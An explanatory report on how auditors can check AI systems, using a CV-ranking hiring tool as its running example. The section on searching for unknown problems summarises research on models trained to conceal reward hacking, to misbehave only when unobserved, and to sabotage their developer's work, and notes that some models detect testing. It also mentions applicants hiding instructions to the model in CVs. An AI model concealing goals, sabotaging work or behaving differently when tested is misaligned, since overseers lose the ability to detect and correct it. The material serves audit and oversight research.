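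Driouich, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *ComplianceAtlas*, tested a program that looks for gaps in answers to compliance questionnaires. They used 41 items from nine AI systems, in which a compliance specialist and an AI engineer had identified 37 gaps. The program combines fixed rules with a language model and has to name the exact type of gap, such as "measures accuracy but has no pass mark". Its published rates imply that it found 32 of the 37 gaps and raised eight false alarms. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, found 24 and raised 29 false alarms when given a few examples but no fixed rules.

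Rules were especially good at simple comparisons, such as checking whether a company keeps its logs for the six months the Act requires. But Driouich and colleagues didn't formally measure how often their two experts agreed. With only 37 gaps, a few different labels would noticeably change the result.

TERE4AI, the program that searched the open-source CV-ranking tool's documentation for 44 facts, is more cautious. It keeps a fact only if it can point to a supporting quotation, and leaves the rest blank. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues also ran it on a medical imaging system, where 39 of the 44 facts stayed blank. Five AI ethics experts checked the 15 facts it proposed for the two systems, and a majority accepted each one. An auditor can send the blanks to the provider as a list of questions.

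A second language model reviews the requirements that TERE4AI drafts. On 37 sampled requirements, this reviewer always agreed with the majority of experts about correctness. However, the majority had rated all 37 as correct, so a reviewer that approved everything would have done equally well. The test used recent models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but it can't show whether the reviewer would catch an incorrect requirement.

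Other benchmarks measure knowledge of the law. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) contains 110 questions about the Act, and *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) includes a task that involves sorting systems by risk level. A model could do well on both and still fail to notice that information is missing from a technical file.

Free online compliance checkers mostly stop at classifying a system's risk. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, examined 12 of them. Ten covered the test for whether a system is high-risk, but only four or five covered each of the duties that follow, such as logging and data governance. Most rely on the user's own answers. One chatbot wrongly classified a system as prohibited, then correctly changed its answer to high-risk when the user objected. A checker whose answer changes when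 a user objects is still of little use to an auditor. Tao and colleagues warn that the checkers may create a false sense of compliance.

### A complete file can still be false

The main objection to all these methods is that the audited company supplies the material. A program can detect that a bias test is missing from the file, but it can't verify that a recorded test ever took place. Marino and colleagues warn that developers could word their documents to get a better result from the model that assesses them.

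Their benchmark also shows that convincing documentation is now cheap to produce. A small, inexpensive model wrote every excerpt, and none of the 120 systems existed, yet the experts' median rating for plausibility was 4 out of 5. This suggests that fluent, detailed documentation is now weak evidence that anyone did the work it describes, so an auditor needs something that the company can't simply write. The experts knew that their task was to judge plausibility, so the result doesn't prove that the excerpts would deceive a working auditor.

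### Logs that nobody can quietly change

One answer is a hash chain, a log in which each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If somebody changes an entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. *Mandato* (2026), a design for logging the actions of AI agents, adds regular time stamps from an outside service. An auditor with the log and the time stamps can then check, without trusting the company, that nobody has altered or removed an entry.

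The outside service is essential, because a company that controls the whole chain could recalculate every hash. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) describes a similar log for AI agents, with the check value stored on the same machine as the log, and acknowledges that this does not replace an outside anchor.

With a log like *Mandato*'s, the tool company couldn't lower the rejected applicant's score from 41 to 31 after she complained. The company could also store a hash of her CV instead of the CV itself, which would reduce the personal data it holds. If she still had the identical file, she could later prove that it was the one the tool had scored.

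The log proves that an entry hasn't changed since it was time-stamped, but not that the entry was true when the software wrote it or that the software logged every applicant. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) adds that logs can support human oversight but don't satisfy the oversight duty by themselves. For example, an unaltered log showing that a recruiter approved 400 rankings in an hour would be fairly good evidence that oversight had failed.

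### Proof of which model or data a company used

A company can also use cryptography to prove some facts about a model it keeps secret. It publishes a commitment, a value that ties it to one model without revealing the model. It then produces a zero-knowledge proof, which lets an auditor verify that a statement about the model is true without learning anything else.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that a proof of inference shows that the committed model produced a given output from a given input, while a proof of training shows that the company carried out each training step on the committed data. For the hiring tool, a proof of inference would show that the model company hadn't switched models before scoring an applicant. Neither kind of proof shows that a score was fair. *ZKPROV* (2025) points out that proofs of inference also don't show which data trained the model,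 and proposes a way to tie a model to an approved dataset.

A commitment can also let a company answer questions that nobody thought to ask at the time. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which a developer commits to its training data and model, then proves that its answers to auditors' queries are correct. An auditor could ask years later how many CVs in the data came from women. This works only if the developer made the commitment at the start and kept the data.

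The main obstacle is computing time. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that a full proof can take hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters. At 200 seconds each, proofs for 1,000 applicants would take about 56 hours if produced one after another. The paper's method checks only samples of the model's internal calculations, which cuts the time to milliseconds but gives a statistical assurance instead of a full proof. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* argues that full proofs suit on-demand audits, where the company needs only a few.

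*zkLLMPoT* (2026) is designed for such an audit. The company commits to its model, the auditor chooses the test texts, and the company proves how well the model did on them. Proving the operations covered took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model. The auditor could verify each proof in under half a second. The test texts were 512 tokens long, which is probably too short for a CV, a job description and a page of scoring instructions.

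*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) found that a valid proof on test data the company already knew may not hold for new data, so audits need fresh, independent data.

### Spot checks on the running service

An auditor can also compare the records with the service itself. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a provider of rented language models might advertise one model but run a smaller, cheaper one, while the customer sees only the text it returns. A good test must detect such substitutions without flagging honest providers.

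*API-TAIL* (2026) detects model substitution by calculating how unlikely each response would be if the advertised model had written it. Legitimate differences in settings make the whole batch more or less unlikely, while another model produces individual responses that are unusual for the advertised model at any setting. The researchers tested the method on 143,955 responses from real services, including 26 honest services and six substitute models.

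The method requires running text through the advertised model to compute each word's probability. That is possible for the freely downloadable models in the test, but the hiring tool's auditor would need the model company's help to do it for a closed model. A provider may also swap models for only some requests, which the auditor can't detect from a single response. The auditor can therefore check whether a batch of responses from the current service came from the advertised model, but can't determine which model scored one applicant last March.

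## What can an auditor find out without full records?

An auditor can test the system running today even if missing records make it hard to establish what the system did last March. How much the auditor of the hiring tool can learn depends on what the tool company and the model company let them see.

### Levels of access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) distinguish four main kinds of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. For the hiring tool, these would work roughly as follows.

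| Access | What the auditor gets | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs (black-box) | Submits CVs and reads the scores | Whether changing a name changes the scores of the CVs tested | Why the score changed, and what happens with other CVs |
| Partial (grey-box) | Also sees, for example, how probable the model found each possible score | Whether a name shifts the model's preference slightly without changing the final score | Where in the model the shift comes from |
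| Internals (white-box) | The model's parameters and calculations, and permission to train it further | Whether the model contains tendencies that ordinary tests don't trigger | Whether employers are using this same model |
| Documents and staff (outside-the-box) | Scoring instructions, data, test reports, interviews | Whether the tool company told the model to mark down career gaps | How the tool behaves in practice |

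The hiring tool complicates this scheme because two companies control access. The tool company can show the auditor its scoring instructions, but only the model company can give access to the model's internals. Vadlamani and colleagues expect independent auditors to have partial access, but the employer's auditor would probably get only inputs and outputs plus some of the tool company's documents. This access is still useful because the scoring instructions are in plain English, so the auditor can read them directly.

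Auditors often ask for training data, but they would learn less from it. In *Auditing AI*, Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues use the example of hiring to point out that a developer can build either a discriminatory or a non-discriminatory tool from the same data. The data mainly show how careful the developer was.

### Testing with pairs of applications

The most useful test from the outside compares the scores of paired CVs that differ in one attribute, such as the applicant's first name. The auditor has to rule out chance before drawing a conclusion from the scores.

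Suppose the auditor submits 300 pairs, each with a man's name on one version and a woman's name on the other. In 270 pairs, both versions fall on the same side of the employer's cut-off. In 21 pairs only the man gets through, and in 9 only the woman does. If the name made no difference, each of these 30 pairs would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. That is below the usual 5% threshold, so the auditor has evidence that the name affects who gets an interview.

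The number of pairs needed depends mostly on the size of the effect. The figures below assume that the two versions fall on different sides of the cut-off in 10% of pairs, and that the auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

| True gap between men's and women's selection rates | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 8 percentage points | About 120 |
| 4 percentage points | About 490 |
| 2 percentage points | About 1,960 |

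Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many pairs. The 300 pairs in the example show a gap of four points, but a test of that size would miss a real four-point gap about two times in five. Without pairing, the auditor would need about 2,000 CVs in each of two separate groups of equally qualified people to distinguish a selection rate of 30% from one of 26%.

The tool in this example could still satisfy the four-fifths rule. If it selects 30% of the men and 26% of the women, the impact ratio is 0.87, which is above the 0.8 threshold. The paired test shows that the name affects the tool's output, while the impact ratio compares the groups' selection rates. A tool that penalises parental leave rather than names could pass the paired test and fail the four-fifths rule.

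The tool can score the same CV differently each time, so the auditor should also submit some identical copies. Random variation affects both names equally, so it doesn't create a false gap, but it increases the number of pairs needed.

A campaigner who has no account with the tool company can only send invented applications to the employer and count the interview invitations. If women receive fewer, the campaigner has evidence against the employer but can't tell whether the tool or the recruiters caused the gap.

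The result holds only for the settings and model version tested. Raising the cut-off from 60 to 75 could change the result if the name matters mainly for average applicants. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) notes that a company can also change its model after the audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends that findings state the conditions under which they hold and lapse automatically when a key condition is no longer met. A finding about the hiring tool might lapse when the model company next updates its model, but someone would have to notice the update.

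### Searching for something nobody has described

Paired tests detect bias only on attributes the auditor has thought to test, so they could easily miss a bias against trade union members. Researchers study how well auditors find unknown problems by building a problem into a model and asking others to find it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a form of reward hacking, which means seeking high scores in training by means its developers didn't intend, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the objective was. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found it, while the fourth team, which had neither, did not.

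The researchers knew what objective they had trained into the model, so they could tell whether a team had found it. Auditors of commercial systems almost never have a known answer to check against. But only one team had restricted access, so its result could partly reflect that team's skill or luck. The successful teams had both internals and training data, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. An objective that researchers train into a model may also be easier or harder to find than one that develops by accident.

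AI agents can repeat the game, unlike people who already know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, describes an agent that investigated the same model by chatting with it, searching its training data and using interpretability tools, which put a model's internal calculations into a form people can understand. The agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. It often fixated on an early hypothesis, and running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability and searching the training data were key to success, which supports the result with human teams. However, Anthropic also used this game to develop the agent, so the success rates may overstate its ability.

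A larger experiment gave a different result. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations. An agent investigated each model with different tools and succeeded if at least one of its ten guesses about the behaviour was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58% using only inputs and outputs, and no tool that examined the model's internals did as well. This tool used a second model to write many varied openings, which the target model continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format.

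This doesn't prove that internals are useless, because the agent often used its tools badly. In two-thirds of the runs where it had to write its own openings for plain text, it never tried the tool. How the researchers had trained the models also mattered a great deal. On the hardest group of models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. An auditor who finds nothing in such a model has learned little, whatever their level of access.

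Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, briefly trained models on examples of a suspected behaviour while allowing only a small share of their parameters to change. A model that already has the behaviour should learn to show it more readily than one that doesn't. The researchers built five models that misbehaved only when told that nobody would review their answers, and five similar models that never did. They could distinguish the two groups with the brief training, but not with any of ten prompting techniques. An auditor would need permission to train the model, and the method has not been tried in a realistic audit. The auditor must also suspect the right behaviour beforehand, which for the hiring tool would mean thinking of trade unions.

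Automated auditors also need supervision. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three of five models to sabotage Anthropic's work. A person working with an auditing agent identified all five correctly within two hours, but the agent's own summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The evidence against the other two was in individual conversations and disappeared when the agent averaged over thousands of them. The test was relatively easy because the researchers had not trained these models to hide what they were doing.

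The results can also depend on how the auditing agent is set up. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, measured how often models cheated on impossible coding tasks, on a scale from 1 to 10. In one case, the average score rose from 1.7 to 6.1 when the agent could read records of the model's performance on a related test. In another, giving the agent real software to use as inspiration lowered the score from 4.8 to 1.3. If a regulator set a maximum score of 3, a company could pass or fail depending on which materials the agent had.

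### How much access is enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that inputs and outputs alone are not enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and without further assumptions, passing those tests guarantees nothing about the rest. Auditors also can't examine the parts of a system separately. If the hiring tool gives a low score to a phone photograph of a good CV, the auditor can't tell whether the text extractor misread the photograph or the model misjudged the applicant.

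A model's internals could in principle provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might pander to its users' politics. With outputs alone, an auditor can only collect answers and look for pandering. The auditor would have much stronger evidence that the chatbot doesn't pander if no classifier could predict from its internal calculations whether the user was conservative or liberal. This approach is less promising for the hiring tool, because a model given a CV headed "Maria" probably represents the applicant as a woman, and that alone doesn't show that it uses this information in the score.

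In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), Cen and colleagues are more satisfied with audits that rely on a system's inputs and outputs. They compare such an audit to crash-testing a car, which shows how safe the car is without inspecting each component. They treat this access as the minimum for an informative audit and note that it carries fewer risks than deeper access.

The two positions suit different audits, so they conflict less than they seem to. If the rule is that a name must not affect the score, an auditor can detect a violation from inputs and outputs without knowing how the model works. If the auditor is looking for problems that nobody has specified, documents and the model's internals offer clues about where to look. The results of Sheshadri and colleagues make the case for internals weaker than it was in 2024, but the case for documents is still strong.

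Companies have reasonable objections to deeper access. A leaked model could help competitors or, if it is very capable, criminals. Cen and colleagues think the training procedure is the part most likely to reveal trade secrets. They also suggest limiting the number of queries, since someone with enough answers could in theory reconstruct the model. The hiring tool also raises a privacy problem, because its logs contain the CVs of people who never agreed to show them to an auditor.

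Several arrangements could reduce these risks. An auditor could work remotely, sending an analysis to the company's servers and receiving only the results, so the model stays on those servers. Casper and colleagues also describe a version in which the auditor develops tests on a mock model and mock data, then submits them for the company to run on the real ones. For the hiring tool, this would keep applicants' CVs private, but the auditor would have to trust the company to run the tests properly. Remote access is also hard to design, because an auditor could use some harmless-looking results to reconstruct parts of the model.

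The auditor can instead work in a secure room at the company. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities. Confidentiality agreements and rules on conflicts of interest, both standard in financial auditing, would add legal protection. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests showing the most sensitive material only to some members of the audit team, on site. It also suggests that AI could summarise material too sensitive to share, although the auditor would then need a reason to trust the summary.

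*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes three levels of access to a model, each with a matching level of information about it. The lowest covers inputs and outputs with minimal information, and the highest covers full internals with comprehensive information. The paper links these levels to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators. The proposals are for the most capable models. A model company is unlikely to set up a secure room for the auditor of one warehouse employer, but it could commission one deep audit and share the conclusions with all its customers.

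### Passing the test with a different system

All these methods assume that the system under audit is the one in use. In 2015, American regulators discovered that this was not true of Volkswagen's diesel cars. According to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, software in the cars detected official emissions tests and turned the full emissions controls on only during them. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 590,000 of these cars were sold in the United States, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

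The laboratory measured the emissions correctly, so more laboratory tests would have produced more passes. An AI company has even more control over what an auditor sees, because the system runs on its own computers or a supplier's, and it can change the software at any time. The system the auditor tests can also differ from the one in use by accident. For example, a company might give the auditor a separate test account and forget to apply the latest scoring instructions to it. Some models can also detect that they are probably being tested, even if nobody at the company planned this.

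Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) prove in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* that an auditor whose only source is an interface the company has set up for the audit can't distinguish a fair system from an unfair one behind a fair-looking interface, however many queries the auditor makes. They mention that during the 2024 European Parliament elections, researchers were able to find significant discrepancies between TikTok's official interface for researchers and what the public saw because they had access to both.

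An auditor therefore needs a second source that the company doesn't control. For the hiring tool, this could be scores that the employer recorded for real applicants. The auditor submits the same CVs through the audit interface and counts how often the two scores fall on different sides of the cut-off. Some mismatches will occur even without manipulation, because the tool's scores vary. If scoring the same CV twice normally produces a mismatch 6% of the time, then 127 CVs should produce about eight mismatches, and 13 or more would occur less than 5% of the time. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues warn that the auditor must not take this normal rate from the company, which could inflate it to hide manipulation.

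In the paper's own experiment on a public dataset, 127 such cross-checks alongside a larger set of queries detected manipulation 70% of the time, a useful but incomplete result for a modest amount of work. The approach also depends on the employer having kept the scores and the tool not having changed since.

### Do two interfaces serve the same model?

If the auditor can query both the audit interface and the ordinary one, statistics can help to show whether the same model is behind them. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that needs only the text each interface returns. The auditor sends both interfaces the same prompts several times and measures how similar the answers are, by counting the positions at which two answers have the same token. The test then combines three averages:

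difference = similarity within A + similarity within B − 2 × similarity between A and B

Suppose two answers from the same interface match at 30 positions on average, but an answer from interface A and one from interface B match at only 24. The difference is 30 + 30 − (2 × 24) = 12. To find out whether chance could explain this, the auditor mixes all the answers, divides them at random into two piles and recalculates the difference. The auditor repeats this many times. If the random piles almost never differ by 12 or more, the interfaces probably behave differently.

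The test typically detected 77% of the changes that Gao and colleagues tried, such as compressing a model to make it cheaper to run, using an average of ten answers to each of 25 prompts. They then checked 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, at a cost of less than a dollar per check. Eleven gave answers detectably different from those of Meta's published models. A service might compress a model or add a watermark for ordinary reasons, so a difference doesn't prove dishonesty, but the customer may not know about the change.

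Small changes are much harder to detect. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* reports that programs trained to recognise a model's writing style did no better than chance at telling whether a model had been compressed. Asking a model for its name doesn't help much either, because the answer usually identifies only the model's general family, and the provider can instruct the model to give a different name. The provider can also weaken the statistical tests by mixing in a few answers from another model.

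The problem is worse when honest services use different settings. *API-TAIL* adjusted two older tests, including the one by Gao and colleagues, so that they wouldn't flag honest services for such differences. With 200 requests, neither adjusted test could detect a service that answered 10% of them with another model. The newer method had at least a 69% chance of detecting such a service in 13 of 16 situations. It never succeeded in one situation, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform. A switch between two releases is one of the most likely changes for the hiring tool.

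An auditor without a copy of the model can check for changes by comparing an interface's current outputs with its earlier ones. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that searches for inputs on which the model is almost equally likely to give either of two outputs, because even a tiny change to the model can change which one is more likely. It costs about a thirtieth as much as the next-cheapest method that uses only outputs. The tool company could run such a check every day and keep the results, which would give a later auditor approximate dates for the model company's updates. The check wouldn't show whether an update had made the scores more or less fair, so each detected change would be a reason to repeat the paired test.

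For the hiring tool, the auditor could also send the same CVs through the audit account and the employer's normal account. If the scores differ consistently, the cause could be the model, the scoring instructions or a setting. If they match, the auditor knows only that the two accounts treated those CVs alike during the test. Stronger assurance would require help from the company that runs the model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* suggests trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a chip that can confirm which software is running inside them. They slow a model down less than cryptographic proofs do, but the company would have to install them first.

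## How can an auditor know what normal operation looks like?

An auditor can measure how the hiring tool handles a batch of test CVs. To interpret the result, the auditor also needs to know which CVs, users and settings are normal for the tool, and how it performed under those conditions in the past.

### One system, three accuracy figures

Suppose a program for telling cats from dogs recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester using 900 photos of cats and 100 of dogs measures an accuracy of 94%. Another tester reverses the proportions and measures 86%. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) uses this example to show that two careful testers can disagree. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so on random photos of German cats and dogs the program would be right 90.7% of the time.

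The hiring tool has the same problem, because it reads typed CVs much better than phone photographs. It extracts 91.5% of the details correctly when one CV in ten is a photograph, but only 74% at a warehouse where six in ten are. The tool company could truthfully advertise 91.5% accuracy, even though the tool would misread about a quarter of the details for the warehouse employer.

An auditor who has a separate result for each format can calculate the figure for any employer:

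accuracy = share of typed CVs × 95% + share of photographs × 60%

The calculation requires the employer's own proportions, and perhaps nobody recorded them. It also assumes that all photographs are about equally hard to read. If warehouse applicants take theirs in poor light, the true figure could be well below 74%.

Wiesbrock suggests describing a system's operating conditions as a set of categories with probabilities. The modeller states how common each condition is and how some conditions depend on others, and an algorithm calculates the probabilities of the combinations. Wiesbrock demonstrates this for self-driving trains. For the hiring tool, the modeller could enter that 60% of CVs are photographs and that warehouse applicants send photographs more often than office applicants do. A tester would then draw test CVs in those proportions.

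For a new product, many of these probabilities would be guesses. A representative sample also contains few rare cases. If 2% of applicants write in Polish, a test set of 300 CVs would include about six in Polish, too few to judge how well the tool reads the language. The auditor would do better to test more Polish CVs and give each one less weight in the overall figure.

### What self-driving cars have that hiring tools lack

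Engineers of self-driving cars write down an operational design domain, the set of conditions under which the system is designed to work. The *OpenODD Concept Paper* from ASAM, a standards body for vehicle testing, gives the example of a system that drives only on four-lane divided motorways in dry weather.

EU law requires manufacturers to set such limits. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022, since amended) covers the approval of fully automated vehicles and lists conditions that the driving system must recognise. DGITM's *ODD description elements* (2022), a French transport ministry paper, cites a definition for lane-keeping systems that also includes the range of speeds. Most of these conditions have a rough equivalent for the hiring tool.

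| Condition for a car | Possible equivalent for the hiring tool |
|---|---|
| Rain, snow, fog and light | Sharpness of the scan or photograph |
| Type of road and its markings | File format and layout of the CV |
| Geographical area | Country, language and type of job |
| Speed range | Number of applications each recruiter handles per day |

The regulation defines normal operation as operation within the specified limits and conditions, so an investigator can establish whether a car that crashed in fog was operating normally. The AI Act's nearest concept is the intended purpose, but the definition in Article 3 doesn't list the conditions a provider must specify. One company might describe image quality and languages, while another writes a single sentence.

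Under both laws, the company sets its own limits, but a self-driving car must also detect when it reaches them. If fog is outside its domain and fog comes down, the car must recognise this, stop safely and warn its operator if it has one. The AI Act doesn't expressly require anything similar of a hiring tool, and a language model may well produce a score for a photograph that is too blurred to read. The tool company could add a check that rejects such images and sends them to a recruiter. An auditor could then count the rejected images to see how often applicants fell outside the tool's limits.

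Driving also has an external reference for performance, the competent human driver. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), these systems must drive at least as well as a competent human, and manufacturers must keep monitoring and reporting their performance on the road. The AI Act does not require hiring systems to be compared with competent recruiters.

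### Why a general-purpose model has no such list

The model company sells the same model to schools, software firms and the tool company. It can state which languages the model handles and how much text it accepts, but it can't list every job someone might give it. A car that can drive anywhere poses the same difficulty for driving standards. ISO's (2023) standard for describing operational design domains treats the domain of such a car as unlimited, and is mainly meant for cars with narrower limits.

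Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that without such limits, general-purpose models have too many applications for their risks to be tractable to evaluate. An average over all applications wouldn't help much either. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that teachers writing lesson plans use a model very differently from programmers, and that some tasks are more likely than others to provoke bad behaviour. A model's overall error rate could therefore rise just because more people used it for a difficult task.

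Khlaaf's solution is to assess a model separately for each intended use, much as aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general. The paper proposes describing each use under five headings: the field of application, the people involved, the parts of the system through which harm could arise, protected characteristics such as sex and age, and assets such as data. An auditor of the hiring tool could use these headings to check that the description includes applicants, who never log in to the tool. But someone still has to set limits such as "dry weather only" or how sharp a photograph must be, and the paper leaves open how to estimate the likelihood of each harm.

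The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, published in May 2026, approach the problem through legal responsibility. *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default* (Smith, 2026) quotes a passage under which a system presented by its provider as broadly applicable counts as intended for high-risk uses too, unless its documents consistently exclude them. Broad disclaimers and generic contract clauses are not enough, according to *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). A company that advertised a chatbot for any office task could therefore become the provider of a high-risk recruitment system.

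If the final guidelines keep this passage, providers will have a good reason to document the uses their systems are not intended for. That would help an auditor only a little. A statement such as "not for recruitment" shows that an employer who ranks CVs with the chatbot is using it outside its intended purpose, but it doesn't describe normal performance in any permitted use.

### What practitioners told NIST

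In March 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The report draws on three online workshops held in spring 2025 with about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies. Two reviewers sorted the participants' comments and excerpts from 87 papers into six categories of monitoring. For the hiring tool, these categories would cover the following.

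| Category | What someone would monitor in the hiring tool |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether scores still agree with recruiters' judgements |
| Operations | Whether the service stays available and every part writes its log |
| Human factors | Whether recruiters understand and question the ranking |
| Security | Whether applicants hide instructions to the model in their CVs |
| Compliance | Whether employers use the tool as the law and the contract allow |
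| Large-scale impacts | Whether the same people lose out at many employers |

Participants asked whether anyone had established performance baselines. They also wanted "deviation thresholds", which specify how far a measurement may move before someone has to investigate. The tool company could meet part of this need with little effort by saving a few figures every month and agreeing in advance who responds when they change.

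Ground truth, meaning the correct answers for a system in use, is harder to obtain. Rao and colleagues cite research finding that it is often late, expensive or unavailable. An employer might wait a year for supervisors' ratings of new staff. Until then, it can monitor how many applicants score above 70, but not how many deserved to. Participants also mentioned the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where data are easy to find. Monitoring the share of applicants who score above 70 is an example, because that share is easy to collect but only loosely related to whether the tool chooses well.

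Logs tend to be fragmented because a system's parts run on different machines, often at different companies. For one job application, the text extractor may record a file number, the model company may record a request number, and the employer may record a name. Unless an auditor can match these records, they can't tell whether a low score began with the extractor misreading a photograph.

Participants also said that organisations know little about who uses their systems. One said that the stakes change if the users are children or doctors. Staff may also use AI through personal accounts even when their employer provides an approved tool. If a recruiter pastes CVs into a private chatbot account, the approved tool's logs will be accurate but will omit part of the employer's selection process.

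The report by Rao and colleagues is good evidence that practitioners encounter missing baselines, but it collects expert views and does not measure how common any of these problems is. For the smaller workshop with outsiders, the researchers invited only people with insight into monitoring. They found some papers by following citations from an initial selection. Nobody recorded the workshops, so they worked from notes. Their literature search ended in June 2025, so it misses more recent monitoring methods.

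### A drift calculation

Suppose the tool company did save some figures. In the first month, half of all applicants scored below 40, and 20% scored 70 or more. This month the scores are higher. The population stability index, a common measure of drift, compares the two months:

index = sum over all bands of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Both factors are positive if a share grows and negative if it shrinks, so their product is positive and every change adds to the index.

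| Score | First month | This month | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–39 | 50% | 35% | −0.15 × ln(0.35 ÷ 0.50) = 0.0535 |
| 40–69 | 30% | 35% | 0.05 × ln(0.35 ÷ 0.30) = 0.0077 |
| 70–100 | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(0.30 ÷ 0.20) = 0.0405 |

The total is about 0.10, the conventional threshold for a moderate shift. A company that uses this threshold should look for the cause, because the index doesn't show whether the applicants or the model changed. The index would also be about 0.10 if the scores had fallen from this month's distribution to the first month's.

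The tool can also become much less fair without changing the index. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, and 20% of each group used to score 70 or more. Now 28% of the men and 12% of the women do. The top band still contains 20% of all applicants, and if the changes in the other bands also cancel out, the index is zero. But the women's impact ratio for reaching the top band has fallen from 1.00 to 0.43. The company would have noticed this if it had calculated the index separately for men and women, but it can do that only if it knows applicants' sex.

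A fixed threshold of 0.10 also does not account for the number of applicants. If nothing has changed and 50 people apply each month, the index will exceed 0.10 by chance in about 29% of months. With 100 applicants a month, this happens in about 8% of months, and with 1,000 it almost never happens. A small employer that investigated each of these false alarms would waste a lot of effort.

The company's choices also affect the index. If it combined the two lower bands and tracked only whether applicants scored 70 or more, the index in the table would fall to 0.05. If the same shift happened gradually over five months and the company compared each month only with the one before, each comparison would give an index of about 0.004. An auditor should therefore ask who chose the bands and the reference month, and when.

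None of this works if nobody kept the first month's figures. The auditor could rebuild them from individual scores, but the AI Act requires the company to keep logs for only six months, so it may have deleted those scores. Scoring the old CVs again wouldn't help if the model company had withdrawn the old model. The auditor would then have to start a new baseline, which might record a faulty tool's behaviour as normal.

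### How companies learn what people use a model for

The tool company processes every CV itself, so it can count photographs and languages. But the model company receives text from many businesses and may not know which product sent it or what happens to the answer. Its privacy commitments to business customers can also prevent it from sharing what it does know.

Developers can learn how people use their systems without having staff read everyone's conversations. Software can summarise each conversation, group similar summaries and report only the totals. Rao and colleagues mention Anthropic's usage-analysis tool Clio and a study of ChatGPT as examples of research that gives the public aggregated information.

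Totals like these show roughly what people do, but they can't reliably show why. Suppose a summary showed that 3% of conversations involved comparing CVs. Some of those users might be recruiters ranking applicants, and others might be applicants improving their own CVs. Only the recruiters' use is high-risk under the AI Act. Patterns at one company may also not apply to another, whose model has different abilities and users.

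Outsiders generally see only the few totals that companies choose to publish. Researchers can also study WildChat, a large public collection of real chatbot conversations, though its users may not resemble recruiters at work. If the tool company ran a freely downloadable model on its own computers, perhaps nobody outside the company could observe its use.

User feedback isn't enough to establish what normal operation looks like. One workshop participant expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. Rejected applicants can report even less, since they usually don't know their own scores, let alone anyone else's. The employer's auditor would probably learn more by interviewing recruiters and inspecting a sample of the files they uploaded.

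### Logging and privacy

The most useful log for an auditor would contain every CV in full, with the score, the time and the applicant's sex, age and ethnicity. It would therefore hold detailed personal data about the applicants, most of whom didn't get the job. Workshop participants told NIST that they struggled to make systems transparent without invading users' privacy.

Removing names doesn't solve this. Rao and colleagues cite research on AI agents showing that timestamps and details of an agent's activity could identify its user even when the agent's identifier reveals nothing. The risk of identification is greater with a CV, because a list of previous employers may be enough to identify the applicant.

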